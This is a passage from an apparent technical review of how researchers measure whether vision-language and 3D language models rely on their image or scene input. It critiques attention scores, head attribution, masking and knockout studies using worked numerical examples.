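Wang and Li took the alternation in Gemma as a sign that the model processes text and images in turn instead of combining them. Another possible cause is the model's architecture. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 has five sliding-window layers, in which a token can attend only to nearby positions, for every full-attention layer, which can attend to the whole input. In a prompt with five images, the first examples may fall outside the window, which would change the balance between text and images from layer to layer. Layer type does make a difference in the later Gemma 4. *Attention Sinks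 in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that a few image tokens took 63% to 81% of the attention within the image in some layers, while no image token took a large share in the full-attention layers.

The profile also depends on which position is attending. Wang and Li marked the relevant image regions for 50 questions from another benchmark. In Gemma-3-12B, the answers in the worked examples attended to these regions most strongly around layers 11 to 23. The last position of the prompt gave them a weight of only about 0.0001 in layers 10 to 20, rising to about 0.001 from layer 29. Measuring attention from the example answers would therefore place the peak in the middle of the model, while measuring it from the last position would place it near the end.

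Models that generate images can keep high attention to image tokens in late layers, but only while generating. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues compared the two uses of VILA-U. When it answered questions about images, attention to the image fell from about 30% in the first layer to below 10% in the middle and late layers. When it generated images, the image tokens it had already produced typically received 30% to 60% of attention in early and late layers. These tokens are the model's own output, so attending to them is more like attending to earlier words in a text answer than to an input image. The high figures for generation are therefore not evidence that VILA-U relies more on the images it is asked about.

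### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models with four layers each answer the same question. The table gives the attention mass on the image in each layer, averaged over heads and answer tokens:

| Layer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Both models have an attention score of 0.20, but blocking attention to the image in layers 3 and 4 would remove one eighth of model A's direct attention to the image and seven eighths of model B's. Averaging over only the two middle layers doesn't distinguish the models either, because both then score 0.13.

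The average can also hide the effects of training. If training lowered model A's layer 1 from 0.50 to 0.40 and raised its layer 3 from 0.06 to 0.16, the score would still be 0.20, although attention in layer 3 had nearly tripled. *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models* (2026) compares Qwen3-VL-2B and 4B before and after training with a method called VISE. In the paper's examples, attention to the image increased most in the middle and late layers, so an average over all layers would understate the change there.

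### Visual heads

Heads within the same layer can differ as much as layers do. Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, searched nine LLaVA-type models with 3.8 to 13 billion parameters for "visual heads", which reliably attend to the image. They asked 5,700 counting questions with single-digit answers and recorded how much attention each head gave the image when the model produced the digit. Visual heads clustered in particular layers. Attention to the image was high in the first layers, fell, rose again in intermediate layers and then declined, though it rose again in a few heads near the output. The visual heads were mostly the same within a model family but differed between families.

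The pattern changed on other benchmarks, so Bi and colleagues added a measure of how narrowly each head attends. Their concentration score $C$ is high when most of a head's attention goes to a few tokens and low when it is spread evenly. They combine it with attention mass:

$$\text{score} = m\,\left(1 + C \cdot f(\ell)\right)$$

Here $m$ is the head's attention mass on the image, or on part of it, and $f(\ell)$ decreases with layer number, favouring early layers to compensate for the broad attention of their heads. The score uses attention alone, so it can identify heads that attend to the image but can't show whether the model needs them.

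To test that, Bi and colleagues divided two 7-billion-parameter LLaVA models into early, middle and late thirds and disabled 20 heads at a time. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are present, accuracy fell by the following number of percentage points:

| Part of the model | 20 highest-scoring heads | 20 random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 28.21–29.71 | 2.30–3.95 |
| Middle | 10.58–15.34 | 1.55–2.91 |
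| Late | 1.44–7.21 | 0.96–1.22 |

The high-scoring heads clearly mattered more than random ones, especially early in the model. But disabling a head also stops it from processing text. When Bi and colleagues disabled the 50 highest-scoring early heads, accuracy on POPE fell to between 10% and 16%, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The damaged models must often have failed to answer the question at all, so the test can't isolate the effect of losing visual information.

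### Head attribution

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) blocked only the visual information available to a head. They asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph in one word, using 200 photographs for which the answers were correct. They then replaced the keys and values of the head's visual tokens with averages from 100 other images. The head could still process text normally but could not access the particular image.

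Blocking one head at a time revealed little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect in 80% of cases, probably because other heads compensated. Kim and colleagues therefore blocked a random 75% of the heads, measured the support for the correct word, and repeated this 10,000 times per photograph with different heads. They rescaled the support so that it was 0 with every head blocked and 1 with none blocked, and fitted a linear model:

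$$\hat{\pi}(x) = b + \sum_{n} \theta_n x_n$$

Here $x_n$ is 1 if head $n$ is intact and 0 if it is blocked, $b$ is a constant, and $\theta_n$ estimates the head's contribution. They call this method head attribution. The fitted equation explained on average between 77% and 92% of the variation on combinations held out from the fitting, depending on which of the ten models they tested. Adding up separate contributions from the heads could therefore describe most of the effect.

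The most important heads were generally in the middle and later layers, and their importance did not correlate significantly with their attention to the image. In the LLaVA models, early heads gave the image a lot of attention but contributed little. Recovering 80% of the original support took more heads when they were chosen by attention than when they were chosen by head attribution.

This seems to contradict the masking results of Bi and colleagues, in which early heads mattered most. But Bi and colleagues disabled the heads completely, while Kim and colleagues blocked only the information passing from the image to the text, leaving the heads' text processing intact. So an early head could be essential to the model without carrying much visual information to the text.

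The missing correlation may be a result of the averaging. Kim and colleagues averaged each head's image attention over all the text tokens, but found that visual information reached the answer mainly through a few tokens at the end of the prompt. A head that attended to the image only from those positions would have a low average. Attention from the last position alone might therefore predict a head's importance better.

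Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, found important heads of both kinds in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They made 100 pairs of images with different numbers of black dots but otherwise the same layout. While the model processed one image of a pair, they replaced one head's output with its output for the other image, a form of activation patching. By their threshold, 43 of the 784 heads (5.5%) noticeably affected the count.

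Some of these heads, mainly in layers 18 to 24, attended strongly to the image and transferred information about the number of dots. Others, such as one in layer 26, gave the image little attention but produced outputs that closely matched the final count, apparently using information that earlier heads had copied from the image. Ranking heads by image attention would miss this second kind. The count of 43 heads may also be too low, because Che and colleagues patched heads one at a time and other heads may have compensated.

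### Choosing which layers and heads to average

Averaging over all layers and heads is the easiest choice to reproduce, and it stops the researcher from picking a favourable part of the model. But it can make an important change hard to see. If the 43 counting heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B each raised their attention to the image from 0.3 to 0.6 and the other heads stayed the same, the overall score would rise by only about 0.016. "All layers" also doesn't mean the same thing in every model. *Vision-Language Grounding as Bidirectional Concept Correspondence* (2026) analyses attention in Qwen3.5 only at layers 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, which use full attention. Layers that use linear attention, a substitute that needs less compute, never compute softmax weights, so they have no attention mass to average.

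Averaging over the middle layers has some experimental support. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Che and colleagues found that information about the number of dots moved from the image tokens to the last token of the prompt mainly in layers 15 to 22 of 28. A middle-layer average would capture that stage, but it would miss information taken from the image in earlier layers, and it would miss late attention from the last position in models such as Gemma-3-12B. Selecting the layer where image attention peaks is risky because much of that attention may go to attention sinks. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* reports that in seven of ten models, sinks took between a quarter and four fifths of the attention within the image at that layer. Researchers should also fix the range of layers before they compare a model's scores from before and after training, since otherwise they could choose layers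 that happened to change in the expected direction.

Selecting heads by head attribution comes closest to measuring the attention that affects the answer. When Kim and colleagues weighted heads and text tokens by importance, attention to individual image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B correlated at 0.70 with those tokens' contributions to the answer. The method takes a lot of compute, about 160 GPU hours for 200 images, and the selection may not carry over to other tasks. The important heads stayed much the same when Kim and colleagues reworded the question, but Che and colleagues found little overlap between the heads for recognising colours and those for other tasks. Even with the right heads, attention to the image would leave out image information that reaches the answer indirectly through text tokens. Selecting heads by their image attention takes less compute but is circular, because choosing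 heads that attend strongly to the image guarantees a high score.

The choice between the mean and the maximum matters most when heads are specialised. Suppose one layer has four heads with image attention of 0.77, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and another has four at 0.20 each. The mean is 0.20 in both layers, while the maximum is 0.77 in the first and 0.20 in the second. The maximum reveals the strong head, but that head may be one of the early LLaVA heads that attend to the image and contribute little. The maximum would also stay at 0.77 if the other three heads rose to 0.50. Publishing the average for every layer and head, which takes 1,024 numbers for LLaVA-1.5-7B, would let readers calculate any of these summaries.

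## What the score has shown in 3D language models

Ma and colleagues retrained two 3D language models, LEO and Chat-Scene, to discourage guessing. They found higher attention to the 3D tokens afterwards and concluded that the models now relied more on the scene. The strength of that conclusion depends on how they identified guessable questions, what the new training rewarded, and which tests they ran on the retrained models.

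### Blind fine-tuning

The study starts with SQA3D, a benchmark of 3,519 test questions about scanned rooms. Each question comes with a short description of where an observer is standing and which way they are facing, so a phrase like "on my right" has a definite meaning. Accuracy on SQA3D had risen from 30% to over 50% in recent years, which looked like progress in spatial reasoning.

Ma and colleagues trained blind versions of several 3D models to find out how much of this accuracy depended on 3D input from the room. In this blind fine-tuning, a model learns to predict each token of the correct answer from only the situation, the question and the earlier answer tokens.

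LEO scored 52.2% on SQA3D with 3D input and 50.6% without it. Chat-Scene scored 57.2% with 3D input and 51.4% without it. On ScanQA, an older benchmark whose questions don't specify an observer, LEO scored slightly higher without 3D input (33.0%) than with it (32.3%). All these figures use refined exact match, a lenient marking rule that LEO's developers introduced.

### Filtering out guessable questions

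Ma and colleagues then built a harder benchmark, Real-3DQA, by deleting questions from SQA3D. They deleted every question that any of three models (LEO, Chat-Scene and the earlier 3D-LLM) answered correctly both with 3D input and in its blind version. They also deleted questions that GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, could answer from the text. One deleted question was "What instrument in front of you is ebony and ivory?"

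Comparing LEO with its blind version removed 1,197 questions, while filtering with GPT-4o-mini removed only 112. Unlike a general model, a model trained on SQA3D's own questions learns which answers are common in that dataset. After all the deletions, 1,485 questions remained, or 42% of the original test.

On the remaining questions, LEO's score fell from 52.2% to 19.1% and Chat-Scene's from 57.2% to 22.1%. The score of GPT4Scene, a newer model that was not used in the filtering, fell from 63.3% to 36.9%. On their project page, Ma and colleagues conclude that current 3D models do not truly understand spatial relationships.

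### Reweighted fine-tuning

The new training method gives each answer token a weight, so that tokens which are easy to guess from the text count for less. For the $j$-th token of the correct answer, $y_j$, the weight is:

$$w_j = \frac{\log p_\phi(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x_{\text{text}})}{\log p_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x_{\text{text}})}$$

Here $p_\phi$ is the probability from the blind model, which stays fixed, and $p_\theta$ is the probability from the model in training. The negative logarithm of a probability measures surprise: it is near zero for a token the model expected and large for one it didn't. The weight is thus the blind model's surprise at the correct token divided by the current model's. Training then minimises the weighted loss:

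$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_j w_j \log p_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x_{\text{text}}, x_{\text{3D}})$$

Suppose the correct answer is "TV". The blind model gives it a probability of 0.9 and the current model gives it 0.6, so the surprises are 0.11 and 0.51 and the weight is 0.21. Suppose the answer to another question is "blackboard", and the blind model gives it 0.05 and the current model gives it 0.2. The surprises are then 3.00 and 1.61 and the weight is 1.86, so this question counts about nine times as much as the first.

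Ma and colleagues describe the weight as a comparison between a blind model and a full 3D model. But in the formula, both probabilities depend on the text alone. Their theoretical argument needs this version, because it lets them rewrite the loss as a constant plus:

$$-\sum_j w_j \log \frac{p_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x_{\text{text}}, x_{\text{3D}})}{p_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x_{\text{text}})}$$

The fraction compares the model's probability for the correct answer with the scene and without it, so rewarding a large fraction comes close to rewarding reliance. However, a model can increase the fraction either by answering better with the scene or by answering worse without it. The argument also assumes that the optimiser accounts for how the weights change with the model. If the optimiser instead treats the weights as fixed at each step, as is common in weighted training, the first part of the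 loss is no longer constant and the method is ordinary training with more emphasis on some tokens. The paper doesn't specify which version the experiments used.

The results below are in refined exact match (%). Real-ScanQA is a filtered version of ScanQA that the researchers built in the same way as Real-3DQA.

| Training | LEO, ScanQA | LEO, Real-ScanQA | LEO, SQA3D | LEO, Real-3DQA | Chat-Scene, SQA3D | Chat-Scene, Real-3DQA |
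|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.3 | 6.1 | 52.2 | 19.1 | 57.2 | 22.1 |
| Blind | 33.0 | 5.9 | 50.6 | 13.6 | 51.4 | 14.4 |
| Reweighted | 31.3 | 13.9 | 48.2 | 29.3 | 48.9 | 33.9 |

Reweighting raised LEO's and Chat-Scene's scores on Real-3DQA by more than ten points each. On the full SQA3D test, it lowered LEO's score by 4.0 points and Chat-Scene's by 8.3, leaving both models below their own blind versions.

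Ma and colleagues attribute the fall to lost shortcuts. For Chat-Scene, 591 SQA3D answers changed from right to wrong after reweighting. The filter had removed 441 of those questions, and blind Chat-Scene had answered 413 of the 591 correctly. This is fairly good evidence that the reweighted model guessed less from the text, but it doesn't show what the model did instead.

### The attention measurement

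To see whether the models now used the scene, Ma and colleagues computed both models' attention scores before and after reweighting, on their three random samples of 100 questions from Real-3DQA. They report a significant increase in both models, but show the scores only in a bar chart, without stating the values.

The error bars reflect only the choice of questions. They don't show how much the score would vary between training runs, because the comparison includes only one reweighted version of each model. Training changes nearly every weight in a model, so attention to the 3D tokens could shift for reasons unrelated to the reweighting. If the score were equally likely to rise or fall in each model, it would rise in both one time in four.

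A natural control would be to train the same models for the same number of steps with the ordinary loss. The "ordinary" row in the table doesn't seem to be this control, since its SQA3D and Real-3DQA scores are identical to those of the released LEO and Chat-Scene. If so, the comparison is between models that other groups trained and models that Ma and colleagues trained, which may differ in more than the weighting.

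The accuracy results are more informative than the attention scores because they show that the models' behaviour changed. The attention scores would be useful if separate evidence showed that these two models depend more on the scene when they attend to it more. Removing the scene before and after reweighting would test this.

### Removing the scene from LEO

Ma and colleagues did run such a test on LEO, but only on the released version. They removed or altered parts of its input on SQA3D, without retraining, and measured accuracy (%):

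| Input to the released LEO | Exact match | Refined exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Situation, question and 3D scene | 49.4 | 52.2 |
| 3D scene shuffled | 44.2 | 46.7 |
| 3D scene removed | 32.4 | 43.3 |
| Situation removed | 49.3 | 51.7 |
| Situation and 3D scene removed | 18.6 | 30.1 |
| Question removed | 0.2 | 10.4 |

Removing the scene lowered LEO's exact match score by 17.0 points but its refined exact match score by only 8.9. Refined exact match, the more lenient measure, is 2.8 points higher than exact match with the full input and 10.9 points higher without the scene. So a large part of the drop in exact match probably comes from answers that stayed correct but changed in form.

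Even the smaller figure is much larger than the 1.6 points that separate LEO from its blind version. The released LEO scores 43.3% without the scene, while a LEO trained without it scores 50.6%. The released LEO may have learned to use the scene for some answers that it could have guessed from the text, or the missing scene may be unfamiliar input that disrupts the model. In either case, a model can rely on its 3D input for answers that don't require it.

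The shuffling result is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't define the shuffle. If LEO received the scan of a different room, then the wrong scan lowered its score by only 5.5 points, and most of its correct answers didn't depend on which room it was given. If the shuffle only changed the order of the objects, the result is weak evidence about reliance.

Removing the description of the observer made little difference when the scene was present, which is odd because many of the benchmark's questions are about what is to the observer's left or right. The result suggests that LEO used the scan mainly to identify the objects in the room and guessed among them, instead of working out directions from the observer's position.

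A second test fits this interpretation. Ma and colleagues took 750 questions and turned the observer by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, changing the correct answer to match. LEO answered at least one of the four versions correctly for 46.9% of the questions, at least two for 8.1%, at least three for 1.6%, and all four for 0.4%. Its average accuracy over all 3,000 versions was about 14%. If its success on each version had been independent of the others, the four figures would have been about 46%, 10%, 1% and 0.04%. A correct answer from one direction was therefore almost no help in predicting whether LEO would be right from another. A model that ignored the observer and gave the same answer each time would also tend to be right at most once.

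The researchers summarise this test with a Viewpoint Rotation Score, the mean of the four percentages ("at least one", "at least two", "at least three" and "all four"). They call it stricter than standard metrics, but it always equals average accuracy over the four versions, and only the "all four" percentage is strict.

The study did not repeat any of these tests on the reweighted models, so its inference from attention to reliance, though plausible, remains untested. Reweighted LEO scores 29.3% on Real-3DQA. If its score dropped to 10% without the scene, that would strongly support the claim of greater reliance. If it still scored 25%, most of its accuracy would be coming from the text, however much attention the 3D tokens received.

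### How the filter affects the gain

Ma and colleagues point out that the rise in attention matches the rise in accuracy on Real-3DQA. But part of the rise in accuracy may come from how they built the benchmark. The filter deletes questions partly because the original models answered them correctly, which lowers those models' scores on the remaining questions but doesn't lower the score of a newly trained model.

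If a model and its blind version both answer yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, the filter deletes the quarter of the questions that both get right. The model was right on one third of the remaining questions. If it tosses the coin again for those, its score will rise from 33% to 50%, even though it has learned nothing.

How much this matters for Real-3DQA is unclear, but the published scores allow for a large effect. Filtering removed every question that LEO answered correctly both with and without the scene. If the filter used the same models and marking rule as the results table, the 19.1% of questions that ordinary LEO got right do not overlap with the 13.6% that blind LEO got right. Together they make up 32.7% of the benchmark, more than reweighted LEO's 29.3%. For Chat-Scene, the total is 36.5%, against 33.9% after reweighting. In principle, each reweighted model could have reached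 its score without correctly answering any question that both the ordinary and blind versions missed.

Chat-Scene's answers did change a great deal. Of the 591 answers that went from right to wrong, 150 were on questions that the filter had kept for Real-3DQA. Chat-Scene had originally answered about 328 of the Real-3DQA questions correctly, so after reweighting it got nearly half of those wrong. Blind Chat-Scene had failed on those 150 questions, or the filter would have deleted them, so they are among the questions where the scene is most likely to have helped. To reach 33.9%, the reweighted model must also have gained about 325 new correct answers. These counts are approximate because the study's figures are slightly inconsistent. The percentages imply a net loss of about 467 correct answers on the deleted questions, but only 441 answers to those questions changed from right to wrong.

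The gain seems to be partly real. Reweighting reduces the influence of tokens that the blind model can guess, so the new correct answers are unlikely to be mostly the blind model's guesses. The gain is also large for both models. But Real-ScanQA doesn't independently confirm the gain, because it went through the same kind of filter.

The simplest check would be to train LEO again with the ordinary loss and a different random seed, then test it on Real-3DQA. If it scored 25%, more than half of the reported gain would be an effect of the filter. The rotated questions offer another check, because three quarters of them are new and never went through the filter, so the original models are at much less of a disadvantage. Ma and colleagues report rotation results only for the released models.

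### Masking object tokens in LEO

The study of LEO by Zhang, Peng and colleagues measures attention and also removes the tokens that receive it. Their benchmark, ScanReQA, takes spatial relations from ScanQA and reverses them. If a ScanQA question implies that the lamp is to the left of the desk, ScanReQA includes four questions about that relation: what is to the left of the desk, what is to the right of the lamp, where the lamp is relative to the desk, and where the desk is relative to the lamp. A model that has only learned to associate lamps with "left" should fail on some of the four. RelSpatialQA, the part of the benchmark that contains these questions, has 5,523 of them. The 3D models answered all four questions about a relation correctly less than 10% of the time.

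The researchers found that a few object tokens in LEO act as attention sinks, which draw a large weight whatever their content. They masked these tokens and, in a separate test, masked the objects relevant to the question. LEO's accuracy (%) was as follows:

| Tokens masked | ScanQA | RelSpatialQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Attention sinks | 31.8 | 28.4 |
| Relevant objects | 26.5 | 26.3 |

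LEO did no worse without the tokens that received the most attention, and slightly better on ScanQA. Removing the relevant objects lowered its accuracy on both benchmarks. If LEO answered every question in each set, chance would not easily explain either drop or the rise on ScanQA.

The attention score adds up the weights on all the 3D tokens, so a model whose sinks grew stronger would get a higher score even though the extra attention went to tokens it could do without. Ma and colleagues measured attention in the same model but don't report whether the increase after reweighting went to sinks or to relevant objects. Splitting their score into these two parts would make it much more informative.

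Zhang, Peng and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that attention sinks impair spatial reasoning, but their results don't support it well. Masking the sinks improved accuracy on ScanQA, which mixes many kinds of question, but made no difference on RelSpatialQA, which they designed to isolate spatial reasoning.

The drop from masking the relevant objects is also modest, at 3.0 and 2.2 points. LEO kept about nine tenths of its accuracy without the objects the questions were about. It may have guessed many of those answers from the text or the rest of the room.

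Masking all scene input has a much larger effect. LEO fell from 46.8% to 20.8% on ScanQA and from 43.5% to 21.7% on RelSpatialQA. These starting scores are far above the 29.5% and 28.5% in the other test, and the paper doesn't explain why, so the two sets of drops can't be compared directly. Chat-Scene depended less on its scene input, falling from 40.3% to 29.4% on ScanQA. If the attention score tracks reliance, it should be higher for LEO than for Chat-Scene on these questions, but the attention analysis doesn't compare the two models.

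Chat-Scene's results also show a weakness of masking. With its image features masked and its point cloud intact, it scored 25.7% on ScanQA, lower than with everything masked. More information can't make a question harder, so the partly masked input must have disrupted the model's processing. Similar disruption may cause some of the drop in any masking test.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues also masked increasing proportions of LEO's point cloud tokens, but their account of the result contradicts itself. They write that masking 90% of the tokens had no significant effect on ScanQA, and then that accuracy fell by 24% when only 10% of the tokens remained, which is the same condition. They probably meant that accuracy fell sharply only when the last 10% were masked too. A 24-point drop would be close to the 26 points that LEO lost with all scene input masked.

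On that interpretation, LEO could do almost as well with four objects as with the 40 it normally received in these tests. The researchers conclude that a small subset of tokens is critical. This would follow if they had kept the most important tokens, but they don't explain how they chose which to mask. If they chose at random, the four remaining objects would usually not include the relevant one, and the result would suggest that LEO can recognize what kind of room it is in from almost any few objects.

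In an earlier version of the study, Zhang, Peng and colleagues grouped ScanQA responses into batches with different proportions of correct answers and computed the average attention to the point cloud in each batch. The correlation between attention and accuracy was 0.004. Averaging over a batch removes much of the variation between individual questions, so even a small difference in attention between right and wrong answers should have been visible.

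They assumed that high attention means high reliance, and concluded from this result that using the point cloud does not directly affect accuracy. But the same result would appear if using the point cloud did help and attention failed to measure that use. The later masking results favour the second explanation, since some of the most attended tokens contribute nothing and relevant objects do help.

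### Masking the target in Lens3D

The most direct pairing of attention measurements with intervention in a 3D model is in *Lens3D*, by Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026). They trained two models to describe individual objects in detail, including their materials, parts and condition. Larger vision-language models wrote the training descriptions from four well-chosen views with the target object outlined. The 3D models had to produce the same descriptions from 32 ordinary views of the room and the coordinates of the target's centre.

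A model trained in this way could learn to write plausible descriptions of typical cabinets without looking at the cabinet in front of it. To test for this, Huang and colleagues painted a grey rectangle over the target in every view and left its coordinates and the rest of the room unchanged. They ran the test on the version built on 3DRS, a model that treats a room as a series of images with 3D positions attached. They compared its one- or two-sentence summaries with reference descriptions, using word overlap (F1) and similarity of meaning:

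| Model and input | Word overlap | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 3DRS before the new training | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| After training, target visible | 0.489 | 0.753 |
| After training, target masked | 0.369 | 0.560 |

When the target object was hidden, similarity of meaning fell almost to its level before the training, while word overlap kept more than half of its improvement. The model had evidently learned the style and vocabulary of the references, which it could reproduce without seeing the object, but it needed to see the object to get the content right. Measuring word overlap alone would have made the model's reliance on the object look weaker.

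The attention measurements describe how attention was distributed within the images, not how much the images received overall. In the last four layers, 35% of the answer tokens' attention to the images went to the top 5% of patches. The target received 1.29 times the attention it would get from an even spread in the first four layers, four to five times in the middle of the model, and 8.96 times in the last four layers. A target covering 2% of the patches would therefore receive about 18% of the attention to the images in the last four layers.

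Huang and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves the target's appearance from the images and does not rely only on language patterns or coordinates. The masking result supports this on its own, and the attention measurements plausibly explain where the model gets the information. Some of the drop may come from the grey rectangles themselves, which also hide parts of neighbouring objects. Masking an equally large area elsewhere in each view would show how much.

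Both tests used only the trained model, so the results don't show whether training increased its attention to the target or its reliance on it. The results are also averages over all the objects, so they don't show whether the descriptions that suffered most from masking were the ones for which the model had attended most to the target. Checking this would require attention and masking results for the same individual objects.

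## Testing reliance by intervention

The most direct way to test reliance is to change the input or the model's internal processing and measure how the answer changes. Researchers can alter the image or scene before the model receives it, as in the masking tests on LEO, or they can block attention or replace internal vectors inside the model. These methods measure different things and can give opposite results for the same model and task.

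### Changing the input

The simplest test is to run a model on the same questions with the real images and then with substitutes. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) measures how much accuracy drops when the real images are replaced with shuffled ones, and separately with blank ones. If a model scores 70% with real images, 58% with shuffled images and 60% with blank ones, the drops are 12 and 10 points.

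These differences can hide changes in individual answers. If the substitute turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though twenty answers changed. The medical study therefore also counts the answers that stay the same after shuffling. It compares the final choices, because a model may word its reasoning differently and still reach the same choice.

The result also depends on what replaces the image. *PSF-Med* (2026) uses a plain white image, random noise, and an image from a different patient. The other patient's image is the most realistic, but if neither patient has the condition being asked about, the same answer is correct for both. A swap is more informative when the two images have different correct answers.

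In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it. The models in *Mirage*, however, kept most of their accuracy without images, so the effect of removing the image depends heavily on how guessable the questions are.

### Removing most of the image tokens

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested several open models on 300 of POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects and found that removing most of the image tokens barely changed their scores. They removed a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the tokens after the vision encoder had processed each image, and passed the rest to the language model. With 75% removed, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by about 3%, or roughly nine questions. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B did slightly better with 25% removed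 than with none removed.

This doesn't show that the models ignored the image, because random removal rarely hides an object completely. An object that covers 5% of the image takes up about 29 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens. Removing 75% of the tokens at random would leave about seven of them, and the chance of losing all 29 is less than 1 in 4,000. As Lan and colleagues point out, the encoder may also have mixed information between patches before the tokens are removed, so the remaining tokens may carry information about parts of the image whose own tokens are gone.

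The researchers also altered the images before the encoder processed them. POPE accuracy across seven models was as follows:

| Image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 94–98 |
| Top half black | 85–89 |
| Three quarters black | 76–81 |
| Mixed with 50% noise | 78–93 |
| Mixed with 75% noise | 54–75 |
| Entirely black | 50–57 |

Blacking out three quarters of the image lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B by 18 points each, about six times as much as deleting three quarters of the tokens. A solid black area hides whole objects. Lan and colleagues describe the two kinds of result as qualitatively similar, but the difference in size suggests that the models lost little accuracy in the token test largely because the deletions were scattered and the remaining tokens still covered every object.

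A model that scores 50% with a black image may be consistently answering "no" rather than guessing. In a version of the test that also allowed the answer "unknown", LLaVA-1.5-7B and all three Qwen models answered "no" to every question about a black image. That answer is correct for the image they received, since it contains no visible objects. Lan and colleagues call this condition "no image", but they used a black image because some of the models cannot run without an image.

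To test reliance on the object in question, the researchers covered it in images with either a black silhouette of its exact shape or a black box. The models answered "yes" for 93% to 99% of the original images, 67% to 94% of those with a silhouette, and 44% to 84% of those with a box. The silhouettes may have led to more "yes" answers than the boxes partly because a black silhouette of a baseball glove, for example, still looks like a glove.

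The researchers also used an image generator to replace the object with something else in 117 images, so the correct answer became "no". LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered "yes" 63% of the time and Qwen3-VL-4B 27%. Both models had answered "no" to black images, so they were probably relying too little on the object itself and answering from the rest of the picture, such as a baseball field that made a glove likely.

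Measuring probabilities also reveals effects that accuracy misses, because a model can become less sure of an answer without changing it. The average probability of "yes" fell from 0.93 to 0.77 when the researchers painted over the object's shape, and to 0.61 when they painted over a box instead.

*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) subtracts the error rate under a control edit from the error rate under a misleading one to correct for any disturbance that the edit itself causes. To measure reliance on scene context, it erases an object from an image, leaves the things that usually appear with it, and asks the model whether the object is there. The control is a question about an unrelated absent object in the same edited image. If a model is wrong 40% of the time on the first question and 10% on the second, its reliance on context is 30 percentage points.

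### Attention knockout

Attention knockout leaves the input unchanged and blocks chosen connections between positions. The researcher adds minus infinity to the scores of those connections before the softmax, as the causal mask does for later positions. Their exponentials become zero, and the softmax divides the remaining exponentials by a smaller total. If position $t$ gave an attention mass of $m$ to the blocked tokens, and the other scores stay the same, each remaining weight becomes:

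$$a'_{t,s} = \frac{a_{t,s}}{1 - m}$$

In the earlier example, an answer token gave weights of 0.67 to a visual token, 0.24 to a question word and 0.09 to itself. Blocking the visual token triples the other two weights, to 0.73 and 0.27, although nothing about those tokens has changed.

Knockout removes the visual token's content and amplifies everything else. If the visual token's attention weight $m$ is 0.1, the remaining weights grow by 11%, but if $m$ is 0.9, they grow tenfold. Knockout therefore most disturbs the heads that attend most to the image, whether or not they carry useful information. This makes it an imperfect check on the attention score, because a high score itself helps produce a large disturbance. Replacing the visual keys and values with averages from other images, as Kim and colleagues did for head attribution, reduces this problem.

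Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, used knockout to study how the order of question and image affects Qwen3-VL-8B. In all 36 layers, they blocked the last position of the prompt, which produces the answer, from attending to the question, the image, or a random stretch of text. The changes in accuracy on 250 yes-or-no items, in percentage points, were:

| Tokens blocked from the last position | Question before image | Question after image |
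|---|---|---|
| Question | +0.4 | −5.6 |
| Image | −9.6 | 0.0 |
| Random text | +0.4 | −0.8 |

The random text had the same number of tokens as the blocked span. This controls for the number of connections cut, but not for how much the remaining attention weights grow. A stricter control would block text that received the same total attention as the span.

According to an appendix to the study, a model can still answer when the last position can't attend to the question because the question remains in the prompt and every other position can attend to it. Tokens between the question and the answer, such as punctuation or an instruction to answer yes or no, pick up the question's content in early layers. The last position then attends to these relay tokens. The 5.6-point loss measures only what the direct connection added to the information that reached the last position through them.

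When the question came first, blocking the image from every position after the question, instead of only the last, raised the loss from 9.6 to 20.4 points. Some of the extra loss probably came from stopping image information from reaching the last position through other positions. But the positions after the question include the image itself, so the wider block may also have disrupted how the model processed the image.

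If blocking attention to the image doesn't lower accuracy, the model may still have used the image, because information can leak through other tokens. When the question came last, blocking the last position from attending to the image didn't lower accuracy, but the question tokens could still attend to the image and carry its information to the last position. Blocking every position after the image from attending to it prevents this, but accuracy still may not fall, because the model may guess correctly from the question.

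A large loss in performance can also be misleading. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applied knockout to models that control robots. Blocking attention between the images and the instruction while one model, π0.5, processed its input reduced success on a set of long tasks from 93.5% to 0%. Success rose to 71.5% when the tokens that produce the robot's movements were also blocked from attending to the text. Blocking more connections cannot restore missing information, so the first knockout must have corrupted the text vectors in a way that disrupted the robot's actions. The additional block did not help on three other sets of tasks.

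### Activation patching

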